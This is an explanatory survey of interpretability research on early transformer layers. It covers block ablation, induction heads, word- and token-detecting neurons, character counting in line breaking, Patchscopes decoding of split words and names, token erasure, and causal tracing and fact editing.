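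In Pythia, then, the damage grew because the blocks were writing larger updates. The two parts changed differently in OLMo-2 7B, where skipping a block became less harmful during training. These results show that a single damage score combines two quantities that can move in opposite directions. They don't directly measure the effect of skipping the first block, because Tao and colleagues left out the first and last blocks.

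### Zeroing, skipping and averaging

Zeroing what a whole block adds to the residual stream is the same as skipping the block, because the stream passes through unchanged either way. Zeroing only the attention output in a serial block has a different effect, because the MLP still runs, but on an input that lacks the attention heads' contribution.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many texts. Later blocks still receive the constant part of the output and lose only the part that varies. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls this the conservative choice.

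The first MLP of a parallel model, for example, is a lookup table with one row per token. Zeroing its output erases every row, while mean ablation replaces every row with the average one. If the model works well with the average row, most of the damage from zeroing must have come from the missing constant. If it still fails, either the model needs the differences between tokens or the average row is an unfamiliar input, since it may not resemble any real token's row.

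Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation over mean ablation to keep the deletions comparable with the swaps, so their results don't show whether the effect of a deletion comes from a missing constant or from lost information about the token. The same is true of the harm Busigin and Pinter saw when they deleted the first MLP's output on split words.

Mean ablation can also cause damage that has little to do with the function under study. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* describes a test of induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Mean-ablating a selected group of 184 heads in GPT-2 large removed the entire benefit of the repetition, while ablating random groups with the same number of heads in each block removed a median of 20.3%. Such a comparison shows how much of the damage is specific to the selected heads, but researchers can't build an equivalent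 control for the first block, because no other block takes the embeddings as its input.

### Exceptions in other models

Studies from 2026 support the view that early layers are more sensitive in some models, but they also find fragile blocks elsewhere. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tests Falcon-H1, which combines attention with state-space components, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text. Removing all state-space components in the first third of the layers cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 56.8% to 25.5%, about what guessing among four answers would give. Removing those in the last third lowered it only to 53.8%. But removing attention from the middle third reduced the score on grade-school mathematics problems from 40% to zero, so the most important depth can depend on the task.

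Middle blocks also differ from one another. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) reports accuracy on science questions after deletions in Llama 3 8B. Deleting only layer 17 (in the paper's numbering) left accuracy at 72.3%, while deleting only layer 16, 18 or 19 left it at about 82%. Deleting layers 18 and 19 together reduced it to 65.7%, although deleting either one alone had little effect. Deleting blocks one at a time can therefore make two blocks look unimportant even though the model needs at least one of them.

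In Qwen3-8B, the sensitive region may extend beyond the first block. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that accuracy collapsed when a skipped or repeated run of layers crossed a boundary at layer 6. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy without retraining. Garcia overwrote blocks of the same model with their neighbours' weights. For blocks 6 and 7, and for blocks 7 and 8, copying in one of the two directions gave no finite result. This may reflect the same boundary, but it could also be a numerical failure.

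The clearest counterexample is SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 blocks. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that removing its first block changed perplexity by 0.0%, while removing the second raised it by 2,737% and removing the ninth by 2,396%. If this is right, a fragile first block isn't universal. But the result needs an independent check, because the first block's output reaches every later block, so it would be surprising if removing it had no effect, and a fault in how the block was removed could also produce the 0.0% figure. Tao and colleagues tested a larger SmolLM2 model but did not measure its first block.

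### When the next block compensates

A block can also partly undo what the previous block just did. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring blocks add to the residual stream at the same token. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, their cosine similarity averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4, where a negative value means that the second vector partly reverses the first. For unrelated random vectors with 4,096 entries, the similarity would typically be within about 0.02 of zero. Blocks further apart did not reverse each other on average. The reversals were absent at the start of training and were strongest in the first two-thirds of the trained models' layers.

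To test whether one block responds to the other, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of a block's output reached the next. When they doubled it, the next block opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next block's output shifted partly toward the direction of the missing vector, which made up for some of the loss. This compensation was strongest in earlier layers. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the compensation may be a separate process from the reversals.

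They also approximated the next block's response with a linear map. Along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, a change $\Delta$ in the input becomes

$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1+\lambda)\Delta$$

after the next block. Where neighbouring blocks opposed each other, many of the strongest directions in the first block's output had $\lambda$ near −1, so almost nothing remained of them one block later. Others had $\lambda$ near 0.5, so the next block strengthened them. Deleting a block does little lasting damage along the directions that its successor would have erased anyway, even if the block did a lot of computation to produce them.

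These findings make the small damage from removing middle blocks harder to interpret, but they barely change the conclusions about the first block. If the second block compensates for a missing first block, it doesn't do so well enough to keep the predictions accurate. The reversals also can't explain in general why middle blocks are dispensable, because Patrawala and colleagues found none in GPT-2, and Lad and colleagues could delete GPT-2's middle blocks with little harm. Tao and colleagues tested whether Pythia 160M and OLMo-2 7B compensate for a specific missing update. The effect of a disturbance depended on its direction, but the tests did not identify targeted compensation.

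## What early heads, neurons and learned features respond to

To find out what a block does, researchers run the intact model on text and record where each head attends and which inputs activate each neuron. In early blocks, they have found heads that copy the previous token and neurons that respond to particular words or phrases, as we would expect if these blocks join fragments. They have also found heads that count the characters in a line, which has little to do with that task.

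### Copying the previous token

Previous-token heads help the model join "po" and "or". They copy the previous token's identity into the current position's residual stream, which also lets later heads, called induction heads, continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head predicts B after the second A.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the two steps of induction in a sequence A B … A. First, a head at B attends to the previous position and copies A into B's residual stream. Then, at the second A, a head in a later block attends to B because B's residual stream holds the copied A. This second head copies B's identity to the current position, which makes B more likely as the next token.

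The attention score shows why the copy matters. If we ignore position, layer normalization and everything else in the first block, the vector at B after the first step is $e_B + e_A W_{OV}$, where $W_{OV}$ combines the previous-token head's value and output matrices. The induction head's score for B is then

$$e_A W_{QK}\,(e_B + e_A W_{OV})^\top = e_A W_{QK}\, e_B^\top + e_A W_{QK} W_{OV}^\top e_A^\top.$$

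The term $e_A W_{QK}\, e_B^\top$ is a token-token score, the same in every text. The other term is present only if A came directly before B. If the two heads' matrices make this second term large whenever the copied token matches the current one, the mechanism works for any pair of tokens. A single attention layer can't do this, because B's key would contain no information about A.

According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), these two kinds of head are enough for induction in a small two-layer model, but the mechanism is more complex in larger models with MLPs. Induction heads appear abruptly during training, at the same time as in-context learning (the ability to use earlier text to predict later text) sharply improves. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measures this ability as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many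 texts.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models need induction heads to predict synthetic token sequences. Zeroing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. It also made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse, though still better than chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good evidence that the models use induction heads, but it only indirectly supports the role of the earlier previous-token heads, which the experiment did not target.

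Some induction heads seem to use the result of detokenization instead of single tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that attend to the last fragment of a multi-token word, where the model forms a representation of the whole word, and copy the word's meaning. This helps with tasks such as translation. When Feucht and colleagues removed the heads that copy individual tokens, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

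Some heads in the first block attend to tokens far from the current one. *positional kernels of attention heads* sorts first-block heads by how their attention depends on distance and suggests a use for each kind. Heads with a strong preference for nearby positions could detect n-grams without interference from the rest of the text. Heads whose preference fades slowly could average over a passage to summarize it, and long-range heads could find earlier copies of a token for later induction heads to use. Lad and colleagues measured an average preference for nearby tokens in early blocks, but individual heads can have a much longer range than that average suggests.

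### Neurons that respond to words and phrases

An MLP neuron has one vector of input weights and one of output weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call these the key $k_i$ and the value $v_i$. Leaving out biases, the MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i,$$

where $f$ is the nonlinear function. On their account, the key detects a pattern in the text, and the value promotes tokens that are likely to follow it.

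They tested this on a model with 16 blocks and 4,096 neurons per block. They sampled ten neurons from each block and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every neuron. In the first nine blocks, most were shallow patterns, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In blocks 10 to 16, patterns of meaning were more common, such as text about television shows.

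Geva and colleagues also tested 1,600 neurons by deleting one token from the texts that activated each neuron most. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, though this effect was weaker in the upper blocks. This supports the students' labels, since a neuron that detects a final word should stop responding when that word is missing. But the students saw only the strongest activations, and because the model processed each sentence separately, any dependence on an earlier sentence would have gone undetected.

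The evidence for the values was weaker in early blocks. Geva and colleagues checked how often a value's top token matched the next token in the text that activated the neuron most. The match rate was close to zero in the first ten blocks and rose to 3.5% in later blocks, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. They suggest that early layers may represent tokens differently from the output matrix.

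*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term detokenization for what such early neurons do. The paper replaced the MLP's activation function with one that made more neurons interpretable in blinded tests. In these models, early neurons often mapped raw tokens to meanings, and some responded to multi-token words such as "Libertarian". It is hard to infer from these results how ordinary models represent words, because their activation function is different.

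In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for similar neurons in unmodified Pythia models. They chose 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their separate words. For each term, they trained simple classifiers on a few neurons to distinguish it from phrases that contain only one of its words. Many individual neurons separated the two almost perfectly. But in a much larger sample of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases.

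In superposition, a model represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for several features. A single neuron's activation can therefore be ambiguous, but combining neurons can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 on "social security", while another phrase gives one of them an activation of 4 and leaves the others at zero. That one neuron responds more strongly to the other phrase, but the sum of all three is 6 for "social security" and 4 for the other phrase. In Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one block whose summed activation separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other token combinations they observed.

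N-grams suit this arrangement because only one bigram can end at each position, so two bigrams never interfere with each other in the same neurons at once. The weights also fit this explanation, since neurons in roughly the first quarter of the MLPs tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless its input matches well. The examples come from the second to fourth blocks because the first MLP of these parallel models receives only the current token. A classifier shows that the three neurons contain the information, but not that later blocks add them up in the same way.

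### Dead, token-detecting and positional neurons

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined every neuron in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and sorted the neurons by when they were active. OPT's activation function outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, so each neuron is clearly either active or inactive.

| Type | Criterion | Main finding |
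|---|---|---|
| Dead | Never active in more than 20 million tokens of varied text | More than 70% of neurons in some layers of the 66B model, all in the first half |
| Token-detecting | One to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations, and each activates the neuron at least 95% of the time | 5,351 in the 66B model |
| Positional | Activity depends strongly on position in the text | Common in small models; less precise in large ones |

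A dead neuron may still be useful, since it could detect something too rare to have occurred in the sample. Voita and colleagues think early layers have many dead neurons because the simple patterns found there are limited, so a large model can give some of them dedicated neurons and still have neurons left over.

Most token detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. The "weather" detector promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather", so by itself it makes something like a bigram prediction. More than 80% of token detectors have outputs that point away from the tokens that trigger them, which suggests that the model actively removes information about the current token. Belrose and colleagues' logit-lens results for the smallest OPT model suggest that this removal is gradual at best.

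These detectors don't necessarily contradict the near-zero match rate that Geva and colleagues found in early blocks, because the two studies used different methods and models. Geva and colleagues compared every neuron's single top token with a single continuation, whereas Voita and colleagues selected unusually specific neurons and examined several tokens that each one promoted.

Token detectors can also coexist with superposition, since only about 0.2% of the 66B model's roughly 2.4 million MLP neurons meet the criterion. Each layer has detectors for at most 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers don't. Voita and colleagues found similar patterns for bigrams and trigrams.

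To identify positional neurons, they calculated the mutual information between activity and position,

$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f}+(1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right],$$

where $f_p$ is how often the neuron is active at position $p$, $f$ is how often it is active overall, and $T$ is 2,048. The result is zero for a neuron that is equally active at every position. A neuron counted as positional if its value exceeded 0.05.

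In the second layer of the 125M model, ten positional neurons switch on and off over different ranges that together cover every position. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more have no neurons that alternate like this, though some of their neurons still respond to broad ranges of positions. Positional neurons don't fit Geva and colleagues' account of MLPs as memories for text patterns, because their activity barely depends on the text.

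Unlike the other OPT models, the 350M model has no dead neurons, and its neurons are not specialized for a few tokens. It also normalizes after each sublayer, while the others normalize before. Voita and colleagues think this explains the difference. If they are right, a small design choice can strongly affect how early neurons behave.

### How early activations depend on distant text

If early layers mainly process nearby tokens, removing all other tokens should barely change their output. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts by Google DeepMind researchers, tested this. It hypothesized that the first 10–20% of layers process local text and that information from more than ten tokens back enters later.

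They recorded the residual stream at a token in a long passage, then cut the passage to its most recent tokens and recorded the residual stream at the same token again. They subtracted the average vector before computing the cosine similarity of the two recordings, because all residual vectors share a large component that would make any two look alike.

With five tokens of context, the similarity was highest in early layers. It fell gradually until about the eleventh block, then levelled off, with a small rise in the last block. Even with ten tokens, it was usually not close to 1, so some information from further back was already present. At a similarity of 0.9, roughly a fifth of the vector's squared length would still be unaccounted for, since 0.9 squared is 0.81.

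Nearby tokens already affect the residual stream substantially by the end of the first block. Nanda and colleagues tested whether similarity is high in early layers only because the stream still consists mostly of the current token's embedding. When they kept just the current token and a beginning-of-sequence marker, the similarity was much lower than with five tokens, even after the first block.

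The result also depended on the kind of token. With ten tokens of context, words and word fragments outside a list of common words had very high similarity after the first block. Similarity was noticeably lower for common words such as "the" and "of", and lower still for punctuation. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has to combine a fragment with the rest of its word before it can do much else with it, whereas a complete word can start gathering information from distant tokens immediately. Commas may already summarize the clause before them. Some full stops and newlines act as default targets for attention and have unusually large vectors, and cutting the text can change which punctuation marks do this.

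A reader objected that the curves for five and ten tokens fell together, mostly in early layers, which suggests that information from more than ten tokens back enters at the same depth as nearby information. One of the researchers replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances and that the claim was about text perhaps 100 tokens back. Comparing 10, 50 and 100 tokens of context would test that claim more directly. The results support a soft preference for nearby text, with no depth at which distant text is excluded.

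### Counting the characters in a line

In text with a fixed line width, tokens further back become useful to early layers. To predict a line break, a model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, but its input is a list of token IDs that doesn't include their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

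The embeddings encode each token's length, and the first block's heads have to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last newline. Attention can't do this directly because its weights always sum to one, so a head's average over three tokens doesn't show that there were three.

The newline solves this problem by absorbing unused attention. In a simplified version, each token since the newline receives a weight of 0.1 and the newline receives the rest. After three tokens the newline has a weight of 0.7, and after eight it has 0.2. If the newline adds nothing to the output and every other token adds a vector proportional to the token's length in characters, the head's output grows with the number of characters. After ten tokens the newline has no weight left, so a single head of this kind can't count further.

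The trained heads share the work. Each attends only to the newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, with the change coming at a different point for each head. One first-block head works as follows:

1. For about the first four tokens of a line, it attends to the newline. Its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters and opposes counts of 30 to 80.
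2. Once it no longer attends to the newline, its default estimate is 40 characters, or about eight tokens of five characters each.
3. It then corrects the estimate for the lengths of the tokens it attends to. Short tokens shift it toward 10 to 35 characters, and long tokens shift it above 40.
4. When its attention is divided between the newline and other tokens, the output is a mixture of these estimates.

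The outputs of five first-block heads together predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Using 11 heads from the first two blocks raises this to 0.97. The second block's heads also respond to token length, but they can refine the first block's estimate. The attention heads affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs do. Later heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left.

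Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the count. In a line 42 characters long, they replaced the part of the early activations that represents the count with its average for other lengths, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing this part greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. These interventions are stronger evidence than accurately predicting the count from the activations, because they show that the model uses the count.

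Some counting heads treat the string "@@" as the start of a line because it separates sections in a common format for code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, even though the line length stayed the same. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect.

A 150-character line contains more than 30 tokens, so at many positions a ten-token context would not include the newline. Character counting is therefore a form of early processing that differs from detokenization and uses more than the nearest few tokens.

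### Learned features in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues found the counting mechanism with a sparse dictionary, a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a very large set. A sparse autoencoder does this for activations at one point in the model. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, and a crosscoder covers several layers at once. Researchers use these networks to separate the functions that a single neuron combines.

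The crosscoder had 10 million features. In the first block, some responded to short, medium or long tokens. In the second and third blocks, ten responded to different ranges of the character count, such as 35–55 and 45–65. About two of these ten are active at a time, and their relative strengths give a finer estimate of the count than either one alone. Dictionaries of other sizes produced similar ranges, so the ranges are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

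The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a single curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Gurnee and colleagues found the heads easier to explain in terms of this curve than as interactions among many separate features. But their first attempts to find the mechanism without a dictionary of features had failed because they did not know which quantities to look for.

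Later work supports parts of this picture in other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that open models also have sparse-autoencoder features that respond to limited ranges of line position, and that model size alone does not determine how well a model predicts newlines. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), removing a helix-shaped representation of the count at layer 5 (in the paper's numbering) had little effect within the main range of widths but increased errors on wider lines. The model may therefore have other ways to place breaks in shorter lines.

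*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that a model's own MLP neurons are almost as easy to interpret as features from a sparse autoencoder, so dictionaries may not always be necessary. This partly supports Geva and colleagues' approach, but a neuron or feature that is easy to label may still have other functions.

### Why the strongest examples can mislead

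Researchers often label a neuron or feature by looking at the 20 or so inputs that activate it most. This can be misleading because one pattern that activates a neuron slightly more than the rest can fill the whole list, even if it accounts for few of the neuron's activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found that a neuron in the second block of Pythia 70M responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, however, 16 of its top 20 examples were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who saw only those examples would conclude that it detects a piece of German spelling.

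A test set can similarly mislead if it leaves out relevant cases. One neuron in the same study distinguished the titles of scientific papers from random text almost perfectly in a balanced sample. In ordinary text, fewer than half of its activations were on titles, and most of the others were on section headings. Neurons that seemed to detect particular kinds of athlete responded to words about the sport in general, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

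When a feature represents a quantity, its top examples can be accurate but uninformative. In the character-counting study, Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to newlines. They could tell them apart only after plotting each feature's activity against the character count in text they had wrapped themselves. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that automatic labels also often missed a feature's role in counting. Kong and colleagues' labels for units in diffusion models need the same kind of check, because they too are based on the texts that activated each unit most.

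## Decoding words, names and facts from early hidden states

The hidden state at a position is the whole residual-stream vector there after a given block. It contains everything that later blocks can take from that position, whereas a label for one neuron or feature describes only a small part of it. Researchers decode hidden states to find out by which block the model has combined the fragments of a word into a representation of that word, and the words of a name into a representation of a person or place.

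### Probes and Patchscopes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. To test whether the state at "or" still identifies the fragment before it, they collect many hidden states, each paired with the preceding token, and train a linear map from the state to a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the map works on new text, the states contain the preceding token's identity in a form a linear map can extract. A probe needs labelled examples and can only give answers that occurred among them.

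In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) used the language model itself as the decoder. They run the model on a source text and copy the hidden state at one position. Then they run it on a separate target prompt that contains a placeholder, and overwrite the placeholder's state with the copy:

$$\bar h^{(\ell^*)}_{i^*} \leftarrow f\big(h^{(\ell)}_i\big).$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}_i$ is the state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ of the source run, and $\bar h^{(\ell^*)}_{i^*}$ is the state it replaces in the target run. The function $f$ can convert the vector, for example when the two runs use different models, but often leaves it unchanged. The remaining layers then run as usual and the model generates text. If the target prompt is "The capital of X is" and the copied vector identifies a country, the model should name that country's capital. The logit lens is the special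 case in which the copied vector goes straight to the last layer.

The target prompt doesn't contain the source text, so any information about that text must come from the copied vector. But the remaining layers can add knowledge. For example, if the vector identifies only France, they can supply its capital, Paris. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can produce the answer from the vector, but the vector may not have contained it already.

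Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared their method, Patchscopes, with linear probes on twelve tasks, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six tasks and significantly less accurate on one. For naming a company's chief executive, its accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 5.0% for the probe. However, the scoring favored Patchscopes, because its answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one choice of target layer, while the probe had a single guess. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples.

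### From Wales to Diana

Patchscopes can also show how a model works out what a name refers to. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA, on the text "Diana, Princess of Wales" and copied the hidden state at the last token of the name. Their target prompt listed three other subjects, each with a short description, and ended with the placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's hidden state at the same layer with the copied one, so the model continued with a description of whatever the copied state represented.

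| Layer | Description that the model generated |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title of female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles |

The description at first fit only the last word, "Wales", then "Princess of Wales", and finally the whole name. Similarly, the description for "Alexander the Great" was first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and finally of Alexander.

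The later layers may have supplied Diana's dates themselves. They could also have produced her name from the title alone, since she is probably the best-known Princess of Wales. A single example can't rule this out.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in a set of questions about entities. They measured how closely the generated descriptions matched those on Wikipedia. For Vicuna, the match improved over the first five layers and then slowly declined, and it was much worse for the least popular subjects.

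The decline could occur even if the model still represents the subject. When the copied vector enters a later layer, the earlier layers have already processed the placeholder. Generated tokens can attend to the states left over from that processing, which may distort the description.

### When split words become readable

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about words that span several tokens. They found similar trends in all four models they studied: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B.

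They first tested whether hidden states distinguish words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between the words, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. A classifier labelled each hidden state in Llama 2 7B according to the four most similar states in its training set. At the last token, its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13 (in the paper's numbering).

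The classifier might only have detected which fragments often occur together. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where the fragments also form a familiar sequence but the word is incomplete. Accuracy reached only 61%. The classifier's errors at the last token were also understandable, since it rejected some rare words, such as "Unitarianism", and accepted some plausible inventions, such as "nonwith".

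To find out which word a state represents, they split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole into two to five pieces, so that "cats" became "ca" and "ts". They then compared the state at the last piece with every row of the embedding table. Decoding succeeded if the closest row belonged to the original word. They also used typos to produce splits. For example, deleting the "p" from "development" makes the tokenizer split it into "de", "vel" and "oment".

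Words that the tokenizer always splits have no row of their own, so Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes on them. They inserted the hidden state of the word's last token into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and counted the attempt as a success if the model generated all the word's tokens. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Type of word | Decoding method | Success in the best layers | Success in at least one layer |
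|---|---|---|---|
| Whole word, artificially split | Closest embedding | Over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| Whole word with a typo | Closest embedding | About 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Word the tokenizer always splits | Patchscopes | 64% (layers 5–7) | 77.4% |

The difference in depth may reflect the tests used, so it doesn't show that naturally split words form earlier than artificially split ones. The Patchscopes test copies the state into the model's input, so all the layers process it again and may complete a partly assembled word. The comparison with the embedding table uses the state without further processing. It also requires the state to resemble an input embedding, although later layers may represent a word quite differently.

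The model never repeated the remaining 22.6% of naturally split words, whichever layer the state came from. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's inner vocabulary. But repeating a word also requires spelling it out token by token, and the model might fail at this even if it represents the word's meaning well enough to use it.

### What happens to the fragments

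As the hidden state at a word's last token comes to represent the whole word, the word's individual tokens become harder to decode from it. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with a separate probe for each layer and target position. Each probe used the hidden state at one position to predict the current token, the next token, or one of the three previous tokens.

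In ordinary text, the probes for current and previous tokens became gradually less accurate with depth. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy fell sharply within the early layers, and they could no longer recover either "Star" or "Wars" from the hidden state at "Wars". Accuracy fell much less at "Star". Llama 2 7B showed the same sharp drop at the last tokens of about 80,000 Wikipedia words that were split into multiple tokens.

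Feucht and colleagues call this erasure. A shortage of names in the probes' training data probably does not explain it, because sequences from names and from other text were about equally common there, and the first and middle tokens of names did not show the same collapse. When the subject was a single token, the probes could still identify the token before it almost perfectly, so the effect seems to depend on whether the tokens belong to one unit.

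If so, erasure might reveal which sequences a model treats as units. For a token $i$ places away from position $t$, Feucht and colleagues calculated how much the probability that the probe gives to the correct token falls between layers 1 and 9 (in the paper's numbering):

$$\delta(t,i)=P^{(1)}(t+i)-P^{(9)}(t+i).$$

The method scores a sequence by adding the drops for tokens inside it, subtracting the drops for tokens outside it, and averaging the result. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, such as "North Dakota" and "Mediterranean". Of these, 44.9% were split words or named entities. But the method found only 1.6% of the split words in the articles, partly because it kept only sequences it had picked out more than once. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the sequences were split words or entities. That model's vocabulary is four times as large, and many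 of its high-scoring sequences were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". Erasure is therefore visible on average, but it does not reliably identify individual words.

The probes also can't establish that the state has lost the word's fragments, as the term "erasure" suggests. Kaplan and colleagues got the same model, Llama 2 7B, to reproduce every fragment of most words from the last token's state at layers 5–7. Either the state still contains the fragments in a form that a linear probe can't extract, or it identifies the word and the model supplies the spelling from its weights.

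### Tracing facts to a subject's last token

A name such as "The Space Needle" presents the same problem as a split word, but the model must also connect it with facts about the thing it names. Much of the research on this builds on Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who introduced causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, in three ways on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

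1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean hidden state, and let the later layers continue from there.

The effect of a state $h$ is the probability of the correct answer $o$ that it restores,

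$$\mathrm{IE}(h)=P_{\text{restored }h}(o)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(o).$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs at that token, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

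Layer 15 is about a third of the way through the model, well past the first few blocks. To test how earlier layers contribute, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state but kept the MLP outputs at that token frozen at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. An early state at "Needle" therefore helps the model only if later MLPs can process it, whereas a state in the higher layers has already been processed.

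The first attention layers may help combine the parts of a name. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* found that attention at the subject's last token played only a small role in GPT-2 XL, but *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that the earliest attention layers have a strong effect at that token in GPT-J. The latter paper suggests that these layers identify the name and join its parts, while the MLPs retrieve the facts.

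Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed a fuller sequence. They blocked attention between chosen positions to see when information about the subject and the relation reaches the final prediction. On their account, given a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", early MLPs first add many of the subject's attributes to the state at the subject's last token. Information about the relation, "is in downtown", then reaches the final prediction, followed by information about the subject. Attention heads extract the attribute that matches the relation, and they often encode links between subjects and attributes in their weights.

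### Where a fact is carried and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing the model. They treated the second matrix of an MLP as a memory that returns a stored vector $v$ for each input vector $k$. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they calculated the input $k_*$ that the matrix receives at the subject's last token and an output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris". They then slightly changed the matrix so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The method, called ROME, worked well, which seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores the fact.

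*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effect for a fact, as they should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J knows. Many of them had their largest tracing effect in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range of 4–9 that editing methods normally target. Yet edits at layer 6 succeeded, with an average score of 99%. At that layer, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

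The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. This may be partly because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left far more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

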